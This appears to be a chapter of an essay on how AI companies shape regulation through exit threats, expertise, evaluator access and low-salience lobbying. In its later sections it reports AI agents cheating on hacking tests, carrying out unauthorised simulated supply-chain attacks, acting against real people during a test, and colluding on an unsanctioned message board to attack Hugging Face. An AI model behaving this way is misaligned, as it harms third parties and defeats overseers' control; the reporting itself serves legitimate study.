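| Withdraw the product | 0 | 0 |
| Move headquarters, keep selling | 500 − 60 − 25 | 415 |
| Build the data centre elsewhere | 500 − 60 − 5 | 435 |
| Stay and ignore the rule | 500 − 200 | 300 |

Officials can dismiss a threat to withdraw here, because the company would give up 500 to save 60. They should take the threat over the data centre more seriously. If the region would lose 30 in tax revenue, the company could cause that loss at a cost of only 5 to itself. But it would gain from this only if the loss got the rule changed or discouraged the next one. Officials who anticipate lost investment have the most reason to worry about this threat, although carrying it out does the least to free a company from a safety law.

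HSBC's position was closest to the last row. It stayed in Britain and refused, because British regulators could do it only limited harm. The EU has made that strategy harder for AI developers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The foreign revenue that protected HSBC can therefore raise the maximum fine for an AI developer.

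A threat to leave is more believable in a small market. If the company earned only 40 there, it would rather leave than spend 60 on compliance. A small country can reduce this risk by accepting the documents that companies already write for larger regulators, which makes *C* much smaller.

The same calculation applies to single products. If a new feature would earn 10 in the market but cost 25 to make compliant, the company will withhold it and keep selling everything else. We should therefore expect companies to withhold features much more often than they abandon markets.

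A company might also leave a large market if complying there hurt its business everywhere. If one country's rule forced it to delay a model worldwide, and the delay cost 600 in profit from other countries, leaving would be better than complying. Usually, though, the company could release the model elsewhere first.

Threats to leave also weaken when several governments adopt similar rules. Culpepper and Reinke mention that when the EU, Switzerland and the United States adopted rules on executive pay, financial firms warned they would leave. No exodus had happened when Culpepper and Reinke wrote, and the warnings seemed to have had little effect on lawmakers.

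### Altman's remark and products withheld from Europe

Altman's remark about leaving the EU fails this test. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported the remark on 24 May. On the same trip, Altman was looking for a place to put a European research office, according to Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can't leave, won't leave Europe*.

Officials did not seem frightened. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton said there was no point in attempting blackmail (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The Decoder (2023) commented that OpenAI had never planned to hand Google a market of more than 500 million customers. The EU has about 450 million people, but that is still far too many potential customers to give up over the cost of documentation and testing.

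DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* reports that before Altman withdrew the threat, he told Reuters he had heard the draft would "get pulled back". This suggests he expected the text to change, whether or not anyone believed he would leave.

A threat to leave can also be read more generously, as a warning that the rule is impossible to obey and therefore flawed. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but that there were "technical limits to what's possible".

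Companies have withheld individual AI products from Europe, as the test predicts. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. It brought them to European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute with European regulators was over training on personal data. Both companies kept selling their other products in Europe. Both cases are weak evidence about safety rules, because the companies were objecting to competition and privacy law.

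Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public, so withholding a product may not free a developer from the act.

By 2026 developers were making expensive changes to stay in the European market. Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text, which means slightly biasing the model's choice of words so that software can recognise its output. Mike Masnick of Techdirt criticised the EU's requirement and thought Anthropic's approach looked broader than the law demanded. In September 2026 the EU said that AI companies must prove they comply with its safety rules to operate there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The EU would probably have been more cautious if its officials had expected companies to leave.

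### Exit warnings over SB 1047

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense because the bill covered companies doing business in the state, wherever they were headquartered. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and that it had not come true.

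Wiener's reply is a good answer to the idea that an existing developer would move to escape the bill, but a less complete answer to Kwon, who was talking about people. A founder who has not yet rented an office can start a company in Texas at almost no extra cost, and might do so out of a feeling that California is hostile. The founder would still have to obey the law if the company sold its models to Californians and grew large enough for the law to apply. The warning was therefore believable as a prediction about where some new investment would go, but weak as a prediction that companies would escape the law. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test either prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, but that law is milder.

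Owners sometimes move their companies for reasons that have little to do with profit. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, in protest at a state law about gender identity in schools. The test assumes companies care about money, so it will underestimate the risk from an owner who is angry enough to leave anyway. Musk's anger was not about AI regulation, though, and he publicly supported SB 1047 a month later.

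### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. In 2025 it wanted to reorganise that arm so that investors could hold ordinary shares. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed Rob Bonta in California and Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, at least not to oppose the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, a $19 billion funding deal depended on the new structure.

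The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if regulators blocked the plan. SFist (2025) noted that the report relied on unnamed sources and called the move a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI denied the claim and told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline, *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025).

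Moving its headquarters out of California would have achieved little for OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, signed by both sides on 27 October, states that Bonta's authority extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation. To escape that authority, OpenAI would also have had to take its assets and business out of the state, and Delaware would still have had a say.

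OpenAI's position was therefore closer to Wells Fargo's than to HSBC's, because the regulator could hold up something OpenAI badly needed. Altman seems to have understood this. Asianet Newsable, summarising another Wall Street Journal report, says he told Bonta in a call that OpenAI would neither leave California nor sue if Bonta blocked the plan. HSBC, by contrast, had openly threatened to sue.

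Bonta obtained several commitments in the memorandum:

- OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California, subject to the directors' legal duties, and will give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either one.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security questions, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
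- Senior people from the company will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, as long as the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and its circumstances did not materially change. Asianet Newsable reports that he had been prepared to sue. Despite its promise about headquarters, OpenAI could still move if its directors decided that their duties required it. The memorandum would give Bonta three weeks' notice but no veto.

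Critics wanted much more than Bonta's agreement requires. A coalition of over 60 California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent organisation, according to Johnson and Sumagaysay's *OpenAI Just Cut a Deal With California*. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary. Under Bonta's agreement, most of the nonprofit's directors can also sit on the board of the company they oversee. OpenAI promises in the memorandum only that the head of the safety committee and, within a year, one other director will sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. It made a similar promise to Jennings, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

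It is unclear whether the talk of leaving helped OpenAI. California Attorney General Bonta clearly valued the headquarters, because his *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to stay among the things he had secured. But OpenAI had little reason to leave, so it gave up almost nothing by promising to stay. It had also spent months stressing its importance to the state's economy, and San Francisco's mayor called Bonta to emphasise that it was based in the city.

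The memorandum also contains a polite version of the threat about new investment. It says that "as a result of this agreement" OpenAI "is now able to expand its footprint in California". A reader could infer that without the agreement, OpenAI would have expanded elsewhere.

None of this shows that Bonta accepted worse terms because he feared losing the company. He may have thought that he would lose in court, or that a safety committee able to stop releases was worth more than a long lawsuit. Jennings, who had no headquarters to protect, also approved the restructuring. That makes fear of a move less likely to be the main explanation, although California's decision could have influenced hers.

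The agreement did not give OpenAI lasting protection. It left both sides free to pursue other cases, and in May 2026 the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) asked Bonta to revisit it in light of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In November he sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company and accuses them of testing, without proper oversight, models they knew to be dangerous. OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out but promised to keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta probably would not have asked a court to take away some of OpenAI's profits if he had been very afraid of losing the company.

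### When officials believe a bluff

A threat to leave can work even when the company would lose by carrying it out, because officials act on what they believe. In the invented example, suppose officials think the rule is worth 50 a year to the public and that the company's withdrawal would cost the region 600. They will keep the rule only if they put the chance of withdrawal below 50/600, or about 8%. An official who puts it at 10% will drop the rule, even though the company would lose 440 a year by leaving and would almost certainly stay.

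Officials can overestimate or underestimate the strength of a company's position. The British government discovered how strong HSBC's was only when the bank refused. Woll argues that a company's structural advantage depends partly on how officials perceive it, so two governments facing the same company may well behave differently.

Good evidence of a successful bluff over AI rules is hard to find. European officials publicly dismissed Altman's remark, and ordinary lobbying could explain why he expected the draft to soften. In California, some politicians opposed SB 1047 for other reasons and could have repeated the warnings about companies leaving without believing them. Observers might then wrongly credit the threat for the bill's failure.

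A public threat to leave may prompt officials to show that they will not give in to blackmail. A private warning avoids this risk but leaves less evidence for researchers.

Governments can guard against simple bluffs by finding out roughly how much a company earns in their market and whether the law would still apply if the company moved. A claim like Altman's that a rule may be technically impossible to obey will be much harder to judge, because the people best able to check it usually work for the companies.

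## Control of expertise and information

A developer might tell a regulator that a proposed test would delay its next model by four months and catch nothing that its own tests miss. To check this, the regulator would need the model, enough computing power to run the test, records of earlier failures, and staff who can interpret the results. The developer has all of these. A regulator that has none of them can only guess whether to accept the claim, and if it guesses wrong often enough, it will start to defer to the developer. This power is structural because the developer acquires the knowledge through its ordinary business.

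*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more. Intellectual property rights let companies withhold much of what they know from regulators, and a company can choose to share only the results that suit it. Governments can borrow staff from industry, but von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to the industry in their last year in office. Other studies found that companies often preferred to hire the tougher regulators, so the prospect of a job does not always make officials lenient. Regulators can also consult expert panels, but only four of the 52 members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI were ethicists, and the group's guidelines left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance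 of citizens.

### Why complexity favours the company

The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a formal model of this problem in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, while the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. McCarty's main result is that the more complex the subject, the more the outcome favours the firm.

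An invented example, much simpler than McCarty's model, shows why. Suppose the right amount of testing before a release is either 30 or 50 days, with equal odds, and only the company knows which. The company wants to test for 15 days less than it should. If the agency requires 40 days, it will be wrong by 10 days either way, while leaving the decision to the company would produce an error of 15 days.

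If the subject is harder, the right amount of testing might be either 20 or 80 days. The agency's best guess of 50 days will then be wrong by 30, twice as much as the company's choice. Even an agency that cares only about the public should now let the company decide, and the company avoids 15 days of testing. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, McCarty calls such gains "expertise rents". The public is still better off than if the agency had guessed, so this is at most weak capture, and it can happen without anyone being corrupt.

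If the company expects the agency to ask how long it plans to test and then add 15 days, it has less reason to work out how much testing it needs. McCarty finds that when an agency and a firm want different things, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears the agency will take advantage of what it learns. Wallach notes that a legislature might therefore prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry. So a friendly regulator is not proof of capture, because legislators may have accepted some leniency in return for better information.

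Complexity has this effect only if the agency cannot find things out for itself. If it hired testers who could narrow the range back to between 30 and 50 days, it would no longer need to defer. Another solution is to simplify the problem. *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (McCarty, 2013) describes how, after the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up large banks, while others wanted to keep the industry's structure and give regulators more capacity to monitor it. The Dodd-Frank reforms mostly followed the second approach. In AI, a threshold based on training compute is a simplification that is fairly easy to check, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is.

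Wallach questions McCarty's assumptions that an agency can learn the effects of a rule if it spends enough and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second assumption is especially doubtful for AI. When OpenAI assessed the hacking ability of its model GPT-6 Astra before release, it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety framework. If the company is also uncertain, an agency that defers to it gets a guess that is little better than the agency's own and is biased in the company's favour.

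### Regulators with too much to read

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how regulators can also receive too much information. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments. They must by law consider everything they receive, and the law puts almost no limit on how much anyone can send. Wagner defines "information capture" as the excessive use of information to gain control over the resulting rule.

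A company with enough lawyers and engineers can send letters, hold meetings, file long technical comments and then ask the agency to reconsider the final rule, and officials have to deal with all of it. Public interest groups run out of time and money to follow the details, so they drop out even if the company hasn't persuaded them. The agency then loses the people who would have pointed out weak arguments.

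Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Companies send too much information because nothing in the process rewards them for sending less. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires intent, so it would exclude the unintentional version, but the effect on the rule could be the same.

A regulator can have more information than it can read and still lack facts it needs. A developer's safety documents might run to hundreds of pages but omit the one internal test that went badly. Requiring companies to disclose more helps fill in missing facts, but it makes the overload worse if the regulator has too few staff to read the documents.

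Wagner proposes setting the dominant companies against each other. This could work well in AI, because a rival developer knows whether a test really takes four months. It would work less well when every developer wants to avoid the test. Wagner also suggests that courts should trust an agency's decision more when a balanced range of groups took part. Her evidence comes mainly from American rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, but she notes that information capture thrives where technical issues dominate, as they do in AI safety.

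### Attempts to map industry influence

Two studies have tried to map how AI companies influence policy, and both include influence over knowledge. The 17 specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in their early study named these channels:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
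| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Information management is the closest of these to what McCarty and Wagner describe. It came up in only about half of the interviews, but that may understate how common it is, because a specialist is more likely to think of visible advocacy than of a test result that a company never shared.

Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for their 27 mechanisms. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had selected for its coverage of regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Of the 249 instances they found, the most common kind was influence over research and public debate, which includes hyping the technology and playing down its risks. The second most common was evasion of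 the law, such as ignoring privacy or copyright rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Companies surely lobbied at more of these events, so the low figure probably reflects what reporters can see. The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and before discussing their disagreements they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues do not measure how much capture occurs, so their study is useful as a list of mechanisms to look for, but not as evidence of which ones change rules.

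Both studies treat industry funding of research as a means of influence. Birhane and colleagues describe companies that sponsor conferences and doctoral programmes, award joint grants, and pay academics who publish under a university's name. Companies also control the data and computing power that much AI research needs. Luigi Zingales makes a similar argument about economists, who need data from businesses and may hope for a seat on a company's board. Wallach thinks Zingales stretches the word "capture" too far, since Zingales seems to apply it even to economists who consider politics when giving advice.

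Corporate funding does not stop criticism. Birhane and colleagues presented their own critique at a conference that, they say, large technology companies sponsor. Companies' influence over which questions researchers can study is probably a more serious problem. An academic can examine a released model but needs the company's agreement to study an unreleased one or an incident inside the company. Independent funding, which Wei and colleagues recommend, would pay for the academic's time and computing power but would not provide this access.

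### Who gives regulators evidence

The public record shows more directly what companies tell American regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They chose rules and requests that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, and collected 13,698 comments. They then removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical ones from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664.

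The researchers used a language model to find the citations in each comment and checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. They then compared different kinds of commenters using a statistical model that controlled for comment length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
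|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited more than three times as many legal sources. Companies may be describing their experience and leaving the legal case to their associations.

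Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research papers, but much weaker evidence against McCarty or Wagner. The firm McCarty describes gains from knowledge that only it has, so there is no public source to cite. A company that says a test will take four months may cite nothing because its case is weak, or because nobody outside the company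 has ever run the test.

Wagner is concerned with the total volume of information, but the study compares comments of equal length, which removes differences in volume. The study also leaves out attachments, private meetings and phone calls. Its business category covers every kind of company that commented on AI, so it could hide unusual behaviour by the few frontier developers.

The study does not measure whether the comments changed anything, and the earlier research it reviews is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention comments mainly to protect a rule in court.

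### Can outsiders test the models?

McCarty's argument depends on the agency having no independent way to learn. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, is a good test of whether that has to be true for AI. The institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has brought leading technical specialists into government despite paying less than the private sector, and that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Low public pay is therefore an obstacle that a government can overcome, at least for one small and prestigious organisation.

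The AI Security Institute has published findings unfavourable to developers. It tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

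On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" and made the first judgement, and a public body could then check that judgement.

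Private evaluators provide another check on developers, who do not have a monopoly on knowledge of what their models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on 39% of hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

AI firms have much more control over information about what happens inside their own systems. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR could hardly have reconstructed this without OpenAI's records. Its report shows that outsiders can analyse an incident once they have the data, but not that they would learn of one a company kept secret. A duty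 to report incidents helps, though the company still decides first whether an event counts as one.

### Who lets the evaluators in

The British institute cannot legally force a company to share a model. It relies on the developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned in November 2026 that its early access was under threat. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

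OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the institute's December evaluation does not show that it had regained early access. But ordinary customers cannot turn off a model's safeguards, so the institute almost certainly had some help from OpenAI. The developer decides whether to cooperate, and its cooperation seems to vary from one model to the next. Early access matters because a test before release can still lead the company to delay the model or strengthen its safeguards.

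A threat to withhold a model is far more believable than a threat to leave a country. A developer that withholds a model keeps all its customers and loses little except some goodwill, while the institute loses much of its reason to exist. The institute therefore has a motive to be gentle with developers even if no company asks. Its published criticism suggests it has not given in much, but outsiders cannot see what it may have toned down.

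Companies may also have legitimate reasons to hesitate. In August 2026, AI agents in one of the AI Security Institute's own hacking tests took sustained action against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute describes how it paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests in real time. It could resume most of its work by 1 October. Independent testing of dangerous abilities can cause harm, so a government needs good security as well as good researchers.

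Anyone can download and test open-weight models without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If developers refused all access to their closed models, governments could still learn roughly what AI can do, with a delay of about half a year. They would learn much less about the safeguards and behaviour of a particular closed model.

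The American government has a similar body in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the AI Safety Institute until 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release, but these agreements were also voluntary. The EU has gone further with the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses.

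| Evaluator | Source of access to closed models | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation, or public release | Yes, before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements | Yes |
| METR and private evaluators | Agreement with the developer | Yes |
| European Commission | Legal power under the AI Act | Only at the risk of a fine |

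The Commission's power is of little use unless its staff know what to ask for and can understand the answer. Britain has expert staff but no power to compel developers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. This probably helps the institute keep their cooperation, but it also means that its findings lead to changes only if a company or another part of the government acts on them.

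An audit requirement, which SB 53 lacks, would make outside checks routine, but much would depend on who chose the auditor. An auditor hired and paid by the developer has a reason to avoid losing the client. Von Knebel points to Boeing, which won the right to certify some of its own work, and says this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. The regulator could instead choose the auditors and charge the industry for them, but it may then come to depend on the industry's money. American drug companies pay fees towards the review of their own products, and according to Wallach, Carpenter's chapter on the Food and Drug Administration links these fees to hurried and lax reviews.

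In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators cannot learn enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, and that large companies will shape whatever rules are passed. He would rather leave most problems to general laws on fraud, contracts and liability for harm, which courts can adapt case by case.

Courts can order a company to hand over documents, which a regulator that relies on goodwill cannot do. But they usually get involved after someone has suffered harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. Dickinson's argument is strongest against detailed rules that require officials to predict how AI will develop. It is much weaker against a law that gives evaluators access to models, since officials can require a company to allow a test without knowing the results in advance.

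## Lobbying when the public is not watching

Officials who depend on a company's expertise can still overrule the company if enough voters demand it, but voters seldom make demands about technical rules. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) called this quiet politics, in which organised business shapes the rules out of public view and keeps its advantage until voters start to care.

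Public support for a rule may not protect it from lobbying if too few supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose a legislator represents 100,000 voters, 70,000 of whom want strict AI rules, and would lose 1,000 votes to an industry campaign if she kept the rules strict. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, she would lose only 700 votes by weakening the rules, so she gives in to the industry. If 5% would, she would lose 3,500 votes, so she keeps the rules strict.

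### Takeovers and executive pay

Culpepper tested his theory on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to large layoffs, but few voters follow the rules that govern them. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan ended up with very different rules. According to *Quiet politics*, a detailed summary of the book, the rules differed because the managers of large firms wanted different things, not because different parties were in power. In all four countries the managers got the rules they favoured, often against substantial political opposition.

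Culpepper thinks managers owe this success to their capacity for lobbying and to the deference of legislators and reporters, rather than to campaign donations. Managers know how takeovers work, and they sit on the committees that write the rules. Political parties mostly stay out of takeover law because mastering it would win them few votes. Investors who want more takeovers may object, but they lack comparable advantages while voters are indifferent.

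In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee wrote a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired the committee, which included representatives of listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange but no trade unions. Dutch companies largely ignored the code's forty recommendations, and scholars of finance treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper points out that the managers mainly wanted to keep their takeover defences, and they did. A voluntary code on AI safety could succeed in the same sense by keeping a binding law off the agenda, even if no developer followed the code.

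Executive pay is also a technical subject, but voters resent large payments to managers whose companies fail. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes how the Swiss public learned, after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, that managers were paid well even when they had obviously failed. Campaigners started a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006. Despite opposition from business, 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013, twelve years after the collapse.

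The contrast between takeovers and pay does not fully isolate the effect of attention. Pay became a public issue because of scandals, and a scandal also weakens a company's arguments. Some of the apparent effect of attention may therefore be due to the companies' bad behavior.

Culpepper also separated formal rules, such as statutes, from informal ones, such as voluntary codes. Combining this distinction with salience gives four settings in which governments and companies make policy. The AI examples are not Culpepper's.

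| | Low salience | High salience |
|---|---|---|
| Informal rules | Private interest governance: companies write their own rules, as on the Peters Committee. An AI developer revises its safety framework. | Social partnership: organised groups, such as employers and unions, bargain in public view. AI has no close equivalent, because no organisation of similar weight bargains with developers. |
| Formal rules | Bureaucratic network negotiation: officials and specialists settle the details. An agency writes guidance on which AI incidents companies must report. | Partisan contestation: parties compete for votes. Legislators vote on whether federal law should override state AI laws. |

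The same rule can move between these settings. Legislators may pass an AI safety law amid great publicity, then leave officials and companies to work out what it requires when almost nobody is watching.

### When united business loses

Smith's *American Business and Political Power* found that when businesses all lobby for the same thing, they tend to lose unless the public supports them. The study covered well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, according to American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*. Businesses unite over matters that affect nearly all of them, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability. The media cover these matters heavily, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account.

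Smith studied the kind of issues on which Culpepper would expect business to do worst, so the findings do not show that business is weak in general. A developer that wants a narrower definition in an AI bill does not need the Chamber of Commerce's help, and its request will not make the news. Companies also try to shape public opinion, so they may be partly responsible even for victories that have public support.

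Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied nearly 100 randomly chosen lobbying issues and found almost no relationship between money and policy change. Rich and poor groups often worked together, and American politics strongly favours leaving policy as it is. But a company that opposes a new AI rule wants no change, so its successes might not show up in research on what produces change. Companies may also spend most when they are losing, which would hide some of the money's effect.

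Martin Gilens compared the preferences of different groups with government policy on 1,779 issues and found that the average citizen had little or no influence. This seems to contradict Smith, though both may be right if ordinary voters win mainly on the few issues they follow closely. That explanation only partly resolves the conflict, because pollsters had asked the public about all of Gilens's issues, so the issues cannot have been especially obscure.

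### Salience is something people fight over

In March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election. Two years later a referendum on leaving the EU dominated British politics. Morgan and Ibsen use cases like this to argue that no issue naturally attracts or escapes public attention. Scandals and crises can draw attention to an issue, and so can groups that lost out in a private deal and want to reopen it. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) accepts that attention varies with the political context, but still thinks voters in most places care about certain issues, including immigration and income tax.

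AI probably falls between these views. Children's use of chatbots and the price of electricity attract attention fairly easily because people encounter them in daily life. Campaigners will struggle to draw any attention to the amount of computing power at which a safety law starts to cover a model, however hard they try.

Companies sometimes want public attention. After the financial crisis, German banks wanted lenient treatment of loans to small and medium-sized businesses under new European rules. *Noisy business politics* (Keller, 2018) found that they won by drawing attention to the issue and presenting a rule about bank capital as a threat to credit for small firms, which made it hard for opponents to mobilise. Swiss business used similar warnings about investment to defeat a higher inheritance tax. British companies that warned of economic losses from leaving the EU failed, after opponents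 dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear". Unlike Swiss business, British business was also divided on the question.

AI companies can make a comparable argument by citing the race with China, which turns a rule about testing into a question of national security. On Keller's account, this argument should work best when the public finds it legitimate and opponents have no equally simple reply. An AI incident that frightens people would give opponents such a reply.

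Public attention can also change which companies a government listens to. *Lobbying under Pressure* (Woll, 2013) examines the EU's 2010 directive on hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for large investors. France had financial firms on both sides and could have supported either. President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted an alliance with Germany and a reputation for being tough on finance, so his government favoured the firms whose demands suited those aims. Lobbying continued, but companies had to fit their requests to what the government wanted to be seen doing. After an AI scandal, a developer that asks for an audit rule it can easily meet should therefore do better than one that opposes any rule.

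Populist governments can still make private deals with business. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks and campaigned on immigration, but kept negotiating privately with German carmakers over investment and workers' skills. Culpepper thinks populism still damages business because it discredits experts and elites, whose authority is the usual justification for settling matters in private. The Hungarian case suggests that a politician could denounce technology companies over electricity bills and still let them shape the details of a safety rule.

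Privacy also benefits groups other than business. In Denmark, the leading industrial unions negotiated quietly alongside employers, and other unions had to accept the results. AI safety organisations with good access to officials could gain in the same way, and would then have an interest in keeping some discussions quiet.

### The quiet parts of AI policy

Even when AI is in the news, much of what determines a safety law's effect gets little public attention, such as a definition that can determine who has to comply. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate businesses that build products on general-purpose models rather than the companies that make the models. Voters would have seen an AI law under either approach. The final AI Act also placed duties on the model makers, so the lobbying did not fully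 succeed.

Definitions also determine which events companies must report. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the event would fall outside that clause, though it might meet another part of the definition. The wording is not proof of lobbying, since legislators may have wanted to spare officials many trivial reports. But few voters who favour incident reporting would think to ask how the law defines an incident.

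A threshold can lose its effect without being amended. Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10^26 operations, three times SB 53's threshold, to train a model with a certain level of ability, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After two years, the developer can train an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10^26 operations, and that model falls outside the law. Officials can prevent this only by revising the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Hardly anyone besides the affected companies will follow those reviews closely.

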